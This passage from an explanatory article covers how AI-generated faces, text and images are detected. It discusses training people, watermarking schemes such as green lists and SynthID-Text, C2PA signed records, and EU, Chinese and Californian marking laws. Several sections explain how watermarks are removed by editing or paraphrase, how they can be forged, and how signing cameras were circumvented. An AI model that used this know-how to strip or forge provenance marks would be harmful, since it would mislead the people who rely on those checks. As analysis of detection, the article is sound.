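Setting ψ to 1 leaves the face unchanged, while setting it to 0 makes every face the same average one. In between, lower values make the faces more reliable but less varied, so a forger willing to discard more failures can use the same model with a higher ψ to get faces that are further from the average.

### Training people to look for flaws

The obvious remedy is to teach people what to look for. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025), Gray, Davis and colleagues tested five minutes of instruction on common rendering errors, using StyleGAN3 faces. The whole study had 664 participants. According to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Faces Fool Most People, But Photo Training Improves Detection* (2025), people with typical abilities caught 31% of the AI faces without training and 51% with it. Super-recognisers caught 41%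 and 64%.

The untrained figure is well below the 50% expected from random guessing, as expected if the faces looked more real than photographs. Much of the benefit of training for ordinary participants may therefore have come from correcting that false impression.

Lessons about rendering errors also go out of date. Macdonald (2026) points out in *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces* that such clues can disappear with a software update or even a different prompt.

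### Training people on overall impressions

In June 2026, Dawel, George and colleagues, a team led from ANU, proposed a different kind of training in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*. They had 45 people rate faces for distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. Yildirim (2026), in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*, explains that there were six blocks of 96 tasks, with each face labelled as real or AI-generated. The researchers left participants to discover for themselves that the AI faces tended to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive, and less distinctive, memorable and expressive.

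The test used new faces. In one version, participants had to pick out the AI face from a set of one AI face and two real ones. *People can learn to spot AI faces*, by Dawel, Mah and colleagues, reports that average accuracy rose from 40% to 80%, every participant improved, and several came close to 100%. Random guesses would be right a third of the time, so if people guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise the AI face, they recognised it in about 10% of trials before training and 70% after.

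A control group that took the test twice without training ruled out practice as the explanation, and a Canadian laboratory obtained equally strong results. The effect seems solid for these faces. But the task is easier than real life because participants knew exactly one of the three faces was fake and could compare them. Someone looking at a single dating profile has neither advantage, and some real people also have symmetrical, forgettable faces.

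Dawel and colleagues suggest that overall impressions may be a more durable defence than individual flaws because they reflect biases inherent in generative AI. They haven't shown this, since all their faces came from StyleGAN3, a 2021 model, and they acknowledge that the clues may shift with other models. The "overly perfect" look of many Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5 portraits somewhat supports the idea because it resembles the excess symmetry and attractiveness of the StyleGAN3 faces. But those two generators follow written prompts, so a user can ask for a crooked nose and an odd expression.

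### One lesson for every generator, or one for each

Guo and colleagues tested training across five generators, randomly assigning each of 524 people to one generator and one of two lessons. The general lesson covered flaws from all five generators in a five-minute video and ten practice questions. The specific lesson covered only the assigned generator, in one to three minutes and five questions. Everyone judged ten single images before the lesson and ten new ones after it. They also picked the real face in pairs of images. The table shows average accuracy on single images.

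| Generator | General lesson: before | After | Specific lesson: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 57% | 68% | 58% | 68% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65% | 72% | 65% | 79% |
| GRAM-HD | 73% | 77% | 70% | 83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88% | 81% | 89% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 75% | 76% | 82% | 94% |

The general lesson made people worse at judging the Stable Diffusion 3.5 set. Harder pictures in the second test can't be the reason, because the other group improved on the same pictures. Instead, after the general lesson, participants assigned to Stable Diffusion 3.5, StyleGAN3 or GPT-5 mistook more real faces for fakes. They had learned a long list of possible flaws, and ordinary photographs contain things that resemble some of them. The specific lesson did not significantly increase these errors.

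Even the best of these results would produce many false alarms. Participants were 94% accurate on an equal mix of real and GPT-5 faces, and they made more mistakes on the real ones. If 1% of faces were fake, at most about 13% of the faces they flagged would be fake.

Five months later, 342 of the participants took the test again without repeating the lesson. Accuracy had not fallen significantly in any of the 20 comparisons, and results on newly chosen images were similar. About a third of the original participants did not return, and those who did may have been more interested. Still, people seem to remember what they learn about a generator for months.

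The follow-up test used pictures from the same five generators, so it measured how well people remembered the flaws, not whether those flaws lasted. Guo and colleagues also didn't test anyone on a generator that their lesson had left out. The results of the general lesson give an indirect reason for doubt about newer models. The lesson covered GPT-5's flaws, and people who took it caught more of GPT-5's faces but also called more real photographs fake, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

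Some of the cues people kept using may also fit one generator's images better than another's. Five months later, 78% of participants said they relied on unnatural skin, more than any other cue. Strange skin patterns appeared in more than half of the StyleGAN3 images but in none of the GPT-5 images, and overly smooth skin appeared in at most a fifth of the GPT-5 images.

Guo and colleagues recommend specific lessons that trainers update as generators change. Like retraining a detector, this requires examples from each new generator before anyone can learn its flaws. Viewers must also know which lesson applies. In the experiment, the fakes came from the generator participants had just studied, but people looking at a picture on a dating site rarely know which program made it.

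## Watermarks put in by the generator, from 2022

The company that runs a generator can add a watermark to its output, a pattern that looks random to anyone without the secret key. A checker with the key may find the pattern even in text that is otherwise as good as a person's. This can make it unnecessary to search for things the generator did badly or too often, such as overly smooth skin in a portrait or favoured phrases in an essay.

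Text from a language model can carry a watermark because the server draws each token at random, according to the model's probabilities, and the watermark controls that draw.

### Aaronson's proposal

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, worked out an early version of such a watermark while on leave at OpenAI. He described it in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, posted in November 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

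His method replaces the random draw with a pseudorandom function. Its outputs look random, but anyone with the key can recompute them. The function uses the key and the last few tokens to give each candidate for the next token a number r between 0 and 1. If several candidates are equally probable, the server picks the one with the highest number. The choice of words looks ordinary to readers, but a checker with the key can recompute the numbers for a finished text and find that they are suspiciously high.

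Candidates usually have unequal probabilities. The server then picks the token with the largest value of

r^(1/p)

where p is the token's probability. Suppose one word has a probability of 0.9 and draws the number 0.5, while another has a probability of 0.1 and draws 0.8. Their values are 0.46 and 0.11, so the likelier word wins despite its lower number. Averaged over all the numbers the function could produce, each word wins exactly as often as its probability requires. Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, says people found this counterintuitive: the watermark doesn't lower the quality of the text, because it leaves the model's probabilities alone.

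To check a text, the software adds up ln(1/(1 − r)) over all its tokens. An unmarked token contributes 1 on average. A marked token contributes 1.5 on average if the model chose between two equally likely words, and 2.9 if it chose among ten. If only one word was possible, the marked token contributes 1 on average, the same as an unmarked one.

If a quarter of the tokens in a text offered two equally good options and the rest offered no choice, a marked text of 200 tokens would score 225 on average, compared with 200 for an unmarked one. The scores of unmarked texts have a standard deviation of about 14, so the gap is about 1.8 standard deviations, and some unmarked texts would also reach 225. With 800 tokens, the gap grows to 3.5 standard deviations. Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed to give a reasonable signal in a prototype that the OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner had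 built.

OpenAI could instead have stored everything its models wrote and searched the archive for a match. Aaronson thought this might be necessary in high-stakes cases, such as those involving law enforcement, but it raises privacy problems, because an answer about one text could reveal how somebody else had used the model. An archive also wouldn't help with text that anybody might have written, such as a list of prime numbers.

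OpenAI did not adopt the method while Aaronson was there. He says the company worried, among other things, that customers would dislike watermarking and move to a competitor. OpenAI announced a text watermark only in October 2026, in response to European Union (EU) law.

### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that is easier to check by hand. Before the model chooses each token, the software uses the previous token to set a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a new green list and red list. A checker who knows the procedure can recreate the lists from the text alone, without running the language model. In the private version, the lists also depend on a secret key.

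The simplest form bans red tokens altogether, which produces bad text. For example, "Barack" is almost always followed by "Obama", but "Obama" would be on the red list half the time. The researchers therefore preferred a soft version, which adds a constant δ to the score of every green token before the software turns scores into probabilities. With δ = 2, this multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by about 7.4. If a green word and a red word were equally likely before, the model picks the green one 88% of the time. A red word that had a probability of 99.9% keeps at least 99.2%.

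Someone writing without knowledge of the lists will hit green tokens only by chance. If γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, T the number of tokens and G the number of green ones, the test is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number. With γ = 0.5 and 200 tokens, chance would give about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07. A text with 130 green tokens has z = 30/7.07, or about 4.2. Fewer than 2 in 100,000 unmarked texts would score that high. A text with 108 green tokens has z = 8/7.07, or about 1.1, and about 13% of unmarked texts would score at least that high.

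Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at z = 4, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. They had OPT-1.3B, a small open model, write about 500 news passages of 200 tokens each with δ = 2. The passages contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and the test detected 98.4% of the passages. At those rates, about 97% of flagged texts would be watermarked even if only one text in a thousand had a watermark.

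The false positive rate is calculated from the random lists, not from a sample of human writing. This is a large advantage over the detectors that flagged TOEFL essays because they treated a small vocabulary as a sign of AI. A simple word is as likely to be green as an obscure one, whoever writes it. The test also doesn't depend on future models writing differently from people, because it doesn't compare AI writing with human writing.

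The calculation is less reliable for repetitive or short texts, though. If a person writes "Barack Obama" twenty times and "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", the test counts the same accident twenty times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues address this by counting each repeated sequence only once. The test also uses a bell curve to approximate the distribution of the number of green tokens. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) notes that this approximation is for large samples, and develops exact tests instead. For a text of 16 tokens with a quarter of the vocabulary green, the exact chance of reaching z = 4 is about 29 in 100,000, nine times what the bell curve gives.

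### SynthID-Text

The green list changes the model's probabilities, and stronger marks distort the text more. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) presented SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that can avoid this distortion, as Aaronson's does. Google uses SynthID-Text in its Gemini chatbot.

The method chooses each token by a knockout tournament. A version with three rounds works as follows:

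1. The software computes a seed from the secret key and the last four tokens.
2. Three functions use the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. There is one function for each round.
3. The software draws eight candidates from the model's own probabilities. A likely word may appear several times.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher number under the first function wins, and a coin toss breaks ties.
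5. The four winners meet in a second round under the second function, and the last two meet under the third. The final winner becomes the next token.

A marked text therefore contains more tokens with 1s than chance would produce. The checker recomputes all the numbers and averages them, and the result should be close to 0.5 for unmarked text. The winner of a first-round pair has a 1 three times in four if the two candidates are different words, but only half the time if they are the same word, so that pair adds no evidence.

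Each extra round of the tournament adds evidence, but less than the round before. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Drawing candidates one by one for that many rounds would take about a billion draws per token, so software can instead compute how the tournament changes the probabilities. On one of their test systems, the watermark increased the time to generate each token by 0.57%.

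The tournament leaves each token's probability unchanged on average over the seeds, as long as only two candidates meet in each match. Reusing a seed could still cause loops and other repetition, so the software turns off the watermark when the same four tokens come up again in an answer. Even so, the watermark makes answers to the same prompt vary somewhat less.

Google tested whether users noticed a difference by sending a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. Over about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%. Both differences slightly favoured the watermarked model, but neither was statistically significant. These ratings cover only the answers that users chose to rate, and they give only a rough indication of quality. But raters who compared answers to 3,000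 questions side by side also found no significant difference in correctness, helpfulness or three other qualities.

In tests on smaller open models, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than Aaronson's method in texts of the same length. The advantage was greatest when the models had few plausible words to choose from.

### Text with little room for a mark

All these methods need places in the text where more than one word would fit. In *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, Raschka gives the example of "The capital of Germany is", which a good model will almost certainly complete with "Berlin". No key can influence that choice without making the answer wrong. His contrasting example is a short passage about cold weather, in which the sky may be "overcast" or "gray" and the streets "quiet" or "still". Seven such pairs allow 128 versions of the passage.

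A short text can also prove little. Even if the key fully determined all seven choices, an unmarked version would match it by accident one time in 128. A checker who wanted a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 would need at least 15 such choices, and more in practice, because real watermarks only make some choices more likely.

In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' tests, the passages that escaped detection were mostly ones where the model had few likely options for the next word, such as text it had memorised. One was a sports interview reproduced word for word from its training data, which had a z-score of −1.13. Computer code often leaves few options too, although a programmer's comments leave more.

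Proofread text also carries little watermark signal. Anthropic explains that if a person asks Claude to correct only grammar and punctuation, the watermark can exist only in the corrections. If Claude changes 10 words in a 500-word letter, the other 490 are still the author's and match the key no better than other human text.

A watermark depends on the generator having a choice of next words, so better generators can weaken it, even though they don't help anybody guess the key. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, and that training on human judgements can narrow the options further. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's own tests of its new watermark caught about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues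 achieved 98.4% for OPT-1.3B at a far stricter threshold. Greater certainty in the newer model may explain part of the gap, but the two tests used different methods and texts, so comparing them can't isolate the model's effect.

Editing one word can spoil the watermark evidence in the next few as well, because each token's seed depends on the tokens before it. With a four-token window, a token still counts as evidence only if it and the four before it are intact. If someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random, about 24% of tokens meet that condition. With a one-token window, 56% do. The z-score of an average passage from the OPT-1.3B test would drop from 8.4 to about 4.7 with the one-token window, still above the threshold, and to about 2.0 with the four-token window. But the shortest window also makes the pattern easier for outsiders to work out, so designers can't simply choose it.

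Detection fell to 17% after a quarter of the words were changed, according to the title of Rijo's article. That is about what this arithmetic would suggest if OpenAI uses a window of several tokens. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), OpenAI calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

### Watermarks in images

Images have much more room for a watermark. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains about three million colour values, and software can change many of them slightly without a visible effect. The difficulty is making the pattern survive the cropping, resizing and compression that are routine online.

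One common design trains two networks together. The first adds a faint pattern to a picture, and the second learns to recognise that pattern after the training program has cropped, shrunk or compressed the picture. Other methods add the mark while the generator is making the picture, for example by putting a pattern in the noise a diffusion model starts from. Aaronson thought a mark in the pixels would be too easy to remove. He hoped to mark what the picture shows instead, but he didn't know whether this would work.

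Google and OpenAI both use a version of SynthID for images, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026). OpenAI also attaches a signed record to its images, which carries more information than the watermark but may disappear when someone takes a screenshot. The watermark may survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture. If OpenAI's checking tool finds either one, the image almost certainly came from an OpenAI product, though it may have a false caption or later edits. If it finds neither, the image could still have come from OpenAI, because the record may be missing and the watermark too degraded to read.

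### What Claude's watermark proves

Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text in August 2026 and has since extended it to many older Claude models. The company says a positive result means that Claude was likely involved with the text at some point. The mark shows that Claude chose many of the words, but not where the ideas came from or which user or organisation was involved.

A translation by Claude carries the mark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chooses every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned communications teams that press releases written by people could pick up the mark when Claude cleans them up or translates them. The table shows what a check would probably find in several situations, based on Anthropic's descriptions.

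| How the text came about | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Claude wrote a long essay | Mark found |
| A person wrote a speech and Claude translated it | Mark found |
| A person wrote an essay and Claude heavily edited it | Mark found |
| A person wrote a report and Claude corrected the punctuation | No mark found |
| Claude wrote one or two sentences | No mark found |
| Claude wrote an essay and a person rewrote most of it | No mark found |
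| Another company's model wrote an essay | No mark found |

A university's conclusions from a watermark, like those from a detector's flag, depend on its rules. If it allows translation tools, it would have to ask the student what happened, because the watermark doesn't show whether Claude translated the essay or composed it.

The last four rows show why a missing mark is weak evidence of human authorship. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds other reasons AI-generated text may lack a detectable mark. For example, a model may have produced the text before Anthropic added marking to that model. With one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the mark may also be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

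### Models without a mark

The software that draws the tokens adds these watermarks, not the model itself. A company that runs its model on its own servers controls that software. But if the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training), anyone can run the model with software that adds no watermark. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing watermarks on models with published weights is difficult, and that checkers still need other methods for text from companies that don't use watermarks.

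Even if every company marked its output, each would have its own key, so a checker would have to run many tests. Suppose a teacher checks an essay against ten companies' watermarks, each with a false positive rate of 1%. Because the keys are independent, the errors would be too, and an essay written without AI would have a 9.6% chance of at least one false match. To keep the total at 1%, each test would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%, which would make it miss more marked text.

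A watermark on a text is also not certain proof that the watermarked model wrote it. Researchers have removed watermarks from text and images with little loss of quality, and *MarkSec* (2026) describes how attackers can also forge them on text the model never produced. A forged watermark could discredit a genuine document, such as a whistleblower's letter, by making it look AI-generated. The small false positive rates above don't account for forgery, because they measure only how often detectors flag unmarked text by accident.

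### The impossibility theorem

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, no watermark design can be strong. A watermark is strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without making the text or image significantly worse. A weak watermark has to survive only specified changes, such as edits to a limited number of words.

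The theorem makes two assumptions about the attacker:

- **Checking quality:** the attacker can tell whether a new output answers the prompt as well as the original did.
- **Making changes:** the attacker can make random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes can lead from one good answer to essentially any other.

If both hold, the attacker can efficiently turn a marked output into one that is at least as good and very probably has no mark. The attacker doesn't need the key, or even to know which watermarking method the company used. The attack works even if the marked model is more capable than any model the attacker has.

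The result follows because a useful watermark must have a low false positive rate. If the rate is 1%, then on average over the possible keys, at most 1% of the good answers to a prompt carry the mark. The rest are equally good and unmarked, and by the second assumption an attacker can reach them. A designer could mark a larger share of the good answers, but then the test would wrongly flag more answers that people wrote themselves.

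The first assumption becomes more realistic as models improve. Judging an answer is usually no harder than writing it, so a model that can write a good essay can probably grade one. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues could judge text simply by asking a language model, but they needed more specialised tools to judge images. They expected this to change as models learned to handle more kinds of media.

The second assumption is harder to assess. It fails if a question has only one acceptable answer, but a watermark is impossible in that case too. It also may not hold when a question has many good answers but small changes can't turn one into another without spoiling it along the way. Replacing a phrase rarely ruins an essay, but changing one line may break a program or a proof. A more capable model could propose larger changes that keep the whole consistent, and Zhang and colleagues expect this assumption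 to become easier to meet as well.

The theorem requires the attacker's output to be as good as the original, but not to have the same meaning. That is enough for a student who wants any essay that will get the same grade. It is less useful to someone who needs a document to make particular claims in a particular order, unless the quality test includes those requirements. The proof also doesn't show that the attack takes little computation, since it could require many changes.

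### The case for a mark that people can remove

Most people who use a language model aren't attackers in this sense. Zhang and colleagues say weak watermarks can still keep AI-generated text out of training data and make cheating or misinformation harder. Deliberate removal hardly matters for training data, because most people who post AI text online have no reason to hide it from a developer's filter.

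Aaronson makes a similar argument about students. In Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025), he said that most students who cheat put in little effort, since otherwise they would do the work themselves. He agreed that every detection method has workarounds and called watermarking "one more tool in the digital arsenal".

OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of how many students such a tool could catch. Suppose 70% of the students who use ChatGPT for a short assignment hand in its text unchanged, and the rest change a quarter of the words. If the watermark catches 80% of the first group and 17% of the second, it catches 61% overall. Longer assignments would give a stronger signal. The 39% it misses would include most of the students who tried to hide their use of ChatGPT, so the check is better at finding casual use than deliberate deception.

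Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that anyone with an equally good unmarked model can use it instead of removing a watermark. Watermarks therefore make deception harder only to the extent that marked models are better than unmarked ones, and other developers can close that gap in capability.

### The key and the mark

A watermark gives the checker a lasting advantage: knowledge of a key that nobody can work out just by building a better generator. As long as the key stays secret, text by someone who never used the model will match the watermark only by chance.

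A watermark isn't guaranteed to survive. More capable models give attackers better tools for changing a text without spoiling it, and as a generator's next-word predictions become more certain, the mark may be weaker to begin with. A company can replace a leaked key, but it can't restore the mark to text that someone has already rewritten.

A watermark's key also protects text less than a digital signature's key does, because a watermark has to survive some editing to be useful, while a signature fails if anyone changes a single letter. If someone deletes the word "not" from a long statement that Claude wrote, the watermark will almost certainly remain, even though the statement will mean the opposite.

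## Signed records and marking laws, 2021 to December 2026

A digital signature shows whether a file has changed since it was signed, even by a single character. In February 2021, Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) to write a common standard for signed records. These records usually appear under the name Content Credentials.

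A camera can sign a photograph to support its authenticity, and an AI company can sign a generated image to disclose its origin. Signing photographs is voluntary almost everywhere, but the European Union, China and California have passed laws that require AI companies to mark what their generators produce.

### How a digital signature works

The signer has two linked keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anybody may have. Signing and checking take five steps:

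1. The signer's software runs the file through a hash function, which reduces it to a short number called a hash. Changing one pixel produces a completely different hash.
2. The software combines the hash with the private key. The result is the signature.
3. The signature travels with the file.
4. The checker's software computes the hash of the file that arrived.
5. It uses the public key to test whether the signature fits that hash.

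RSA, an old and widely used method, works with small numbers too. In this example, the public key is the pair 55 and 3, and the private key is 27. If a file's hash is 2, the signer raises 2 to the power of 27, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, 18, as the signature. The checker raises 18 to the power of 3, which gives 5,832, and divides by 55. The remainder is 2, which matches the hash, so the signature fits. If somebody has edited the file and its hash is now 7, the signature doesn't fit.

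Anyone could break this example by factoring 55 into 5 × 11 and using the factors to work out the private key. RSA keys in use today contain numbers of more than 600 digits. C2PA also allows signatures based on other mathematics, but the steps are the same. Better generators don't help anyone find the private key. Advances in code-breaking could, but the remedy is longer keys or a different method.

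Signatures have another advantage over the watermarks that AI companies use, because anyone can check a signature with a public key but can't use that key to make one. Those watermarks need the same secret key for checking and marking, so a company that gave everybody the key to check them would also enable everybody to forge them.

### How C2PA ties a record to a file

A C2PA record begins with a list of statements, such as which device or program made the file, when, and whether it used AI. The software hashes each statement and the file itself, skipping the bytes where the record will sit, since a record can't contain its own hash. It puts the hashes into a short document called a claim and signs it. If the picture or any statement later changes, its hash will no longer match the one in the claim.

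The checker also needs to know whose key it was. The record therefore includes a certificate, in which an issuer vouches that the public key belongs to, say, a particular camera maker. The checking software has a list of trusted issuers and rejects or flags certificates from any others.

Honest edits also change a file, so its old hash no longer matches. When a newspaper crops a signed photograph, the editing program writes a new record that contains the old one and describes the crop, then signs it with its own key. A reader can follow the chain back to the camera, but has to trust that each program recorded all its changes.

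### What a valid record proves

A valid record proves that somebody with access to the key signed it, and that neither the record nor the file has changed since. It doesn't prove that the scene was what it seemed to be.

The easiest way to get around a signing camera is to photograph a generated image on a good monitor. This produces a valid and accurate record that a real camera took the picture on a particular date. Sony's system for news organisations adds depth measurements to the record, so that a checker can see whether the camera was facing something flat. These should expose a monitor filling the frame when the picture seems to show a face at arm's length. They help less with a distant skyline, which has little measurable depth even when it is real.

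A record from an AI company is easier to believe, since few people want their photographs taken for fakes. But someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph could put it through an AI editor with instructions to change almost nothing, then circulate the marked copy. OpenAI's public checker looks for signs that OpenAI tools "processed" a file. That wording is accurate because a mark on an edited photograph doesn't show how much of the picture the generator invented.

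### When a signing device fails

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera in August 2025. Within weeks, a photographer found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode would combine a new exposure with an image file already on the memory card and sign the result as a photograph taken by the camera. The existing image could come from any source, including an AI generator. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates it had issued.

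The camera had signed something it should not have signed, although nobody had stolen a key or broken the cryptography. A checker who had only the file could not detect the problem. Revoking the certificates withdraws support from every genuine photograph signed under them too, and it works only if the checking software looks up whether the issuer has revoked a certificate.

In 2010 and 2011 the Russian company ElcomSoft defeated the authentication systems that Canon and Nikon then sold to police forces and news agencies. It broke Nikon's by extracting the signing key from a camera. A camera's owner can take it apart, so its key is harder to protect than one on an AI company's server.

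### Records that go missing

Tampering with a signed record leaves evidence, but a file whose whole record has been deleted looks like any other unsigned file. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists ways a record can be lost by accident, including uploads and downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots.

Social networks routinely discard data attached to pictures, to save space and to protect users who don't want to reveal where they took a photograph. Even if a network kept the signed record, recompressing the picture would invalidate it because the hash would no longer match, unless the network added and signed its own record. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* posted a video from OpenAI's Sora generator to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication that AI had made it.

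The more real photographs lose their records, the less a missing record shows that a picture is fake. Suppose half of a set of pictures are fake and no fake has a camera's record. If 2% of the real photographs still have their records when they reach the viewer, a picture without one has a 50.5% chance of being fake, barely above the 50% chance before the check. If 90% of the real photographs still had records, the chance would be 91%. A missing record would therefore become stronger evidence of a fake as cameras and platforms adopted the standard, whereas looking for bad hands becomes less useful as generators improve. Adoption is far too low for the 90% case. Leica sold the first camera with built-in Content Credentials in 2023, and Google's Pixel 10 brought signing to an ordinary phone in 2025, but most cameras and phones in use don't sign their pictures.

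C2PA has a partial remedy for lost records. A company can keep a copy of the record in a database and watermark the picture with a pointer to that copy. If a screenshot drops the record, a checker who can read the watermark can look up the copy.

### AI companies combine records and watermarks

OpenAI began adding Content Credentials to images from DALL·E 3 in 2024 and later extended them to its newer image generator and to Sora. On 19 May 2026 it announced that it had become a "conforming" producer under C2PA's rules, which gives other companies' software grounds to trust its records. It also announced that it had begun adding Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. On 31 July it added SynthID to audio.

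OpenAI's reasoning is that neither method is enough on its own, since a watermark may survive a screenshot that strips out the record.

Watermarks came to text last. On 5 October OpenAI said it would add a watermark to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks. API customers elsewhere can turn the watermark on for some models, but it is off by default, and Rijo quotes the company as saying it is not making text watermarking "a global default at launch". By contrast, Anthropic's commitments, reproduced by the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), cover output from supported Claude models worldwide and include adding signed records to generated files where the format allows.

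### The EU's rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers, the companies that supply generators, and deployers, the people or organisations that use them professionally. Under Article 50(2), providers must mark synthetic images, video, audio and text in a form that software can read, and make them detectable as synthetic. Under Article 50(4), deployers must disclose deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest.

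Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but generators on the market before that date had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. The law firm William Fry puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) appeared on 20 July, less than two weeks before the rules took effect. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. They describe several limits on the duties:

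- Providers don't have to mark output if the system only assists with standard editing, or doesn't substantially alter what the user put in or its meaning.
- Deployers don't have to label a public-interest text if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.
- People who use a generator for purely personal purposes aren't deployers at all.
- Platforms that only pass on other people's content have no duties under the Act, though the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks.

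The last of these leaves a gap, because a provider can comply fully and a platform can then lawfully discard the record. The watermark may survive, but readers will learn of it only if someone checks for it.

The Act covers companies outside the EU if people use their system's output in the EU. Its exemption for free and open-source AI doesn't apply to Article 50, so a developer who publishes a model's weights still has to consider marking. The law is easier to enforce against that developer than against an anonymous user who runs the weights with software that leaves the mark out.

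### The Code of Practice

The Act requires marking that is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible, but doesn't name a method. Six independent experts appointed by the European Commission's AI Office led the drafting of a more specific Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026 after consultations with more than 187 participants. Signing is voluntary and the Code adds no duties to those in the Act, according to the Commission's web page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The law firm Paul Weiss points out that companies that don't sign must justify their own methods to the authorities, which gives them a practical reason to sign.

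Providers that sign the Code normally have to use at least two layers of marking. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, identifies these as a digitally signed, time-stamped record and an imperceptible watermark. A company may also keep fingerprints or logs of what its models produce, similar to the archive Scott Aaronson considered at OpenAI. C2PA doesn't appear by name in this passage of the Code, but the IPTC believes no other technology meets the Code's description of a signed record.

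The Commission gives the same reason as OpenAI for using layers. It has found no single technique that meets the Act's standard on its own.

Plain text is the exception to the two-layer rule. A chat reply is only a string of characters, with no place to store a signed record. A PDF or word-processor file can hold a record, but copying a paragraph from it into an email leaves the record behind. Text therefore depends mainly on the watermark, which is weakest in this medium.

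According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the Code requires marking for generated text of more than 200 tokens, or about 150 words (*AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*). OpenAI's detector missed about one in five marked passages at that length, but only about one in twenty at 400 tokens. Those figures are for psychology texts, and the detector did substantially worse on mathematics. A company can therefore mark every text the Code covers and still be unable to recognise many of the shorter ones.

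The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. In that time, removing watermarks may become easier.

### China and California

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before the EU's. The Chinese rules require two kinds of label. The first is a visible or audible notice that AI made the content, such as a line of text on a picture or a spoken statement in a recording. The second is hidden in the file's metadata and contains the name of the company that made the content and a reference number for the item. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them.

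The rules also place a duty on platforms. When somebody uploads a file, the platform has to look for the hidden label and sort the file into one of three groups:

- If the platform finds the label, it must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated.
- If it finds no label but the uploader declares that AI was involved, it must tell viewers that the content may be AI-generated.
- If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform finds other signs of generation, it must mark the content as suspected.

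To find files in the last group, a platform must rely on detectors, which make errors. The hidden label is also easy to lose, because it is stored in the file's metadata, not in the picture. China bans people from maliciously deleting, forging or hiding labels, and from supplying tools to do so. Users can ask a provider for a copy without the visible label, but they have to accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

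California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. In October 2025 the legislature amended it and moved its start to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's marking rules. The Act covers images, video and audio, but not text. Each company must put a hidden disclosure in this content, let users add a visible one, and give the public a free tool that checks for the company's own marks.

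The amendment addresses the two points where records tend to fail. From 2027, large platforms must show users any origin data a file carries and must not knowingly strip it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let owners include such data in what they record.

| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date for marking | 2 August 2026 (2 December for older systems) | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
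| Covers text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Duty on platforms | None, but the Commission encourages them to keep marks | Look for labels and tell viewers | Show origin data and not knowingly strip it, from 2027 |
| Duty on camera makers | None | None | Offer signing or similar, from 2028 |

All three laws bind companies that can be found and fined. They cannot force a criminal using a downloaded model to mark a fake, so marking will be most complete on content whose makers least want to deceive.

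### Who can check a mark

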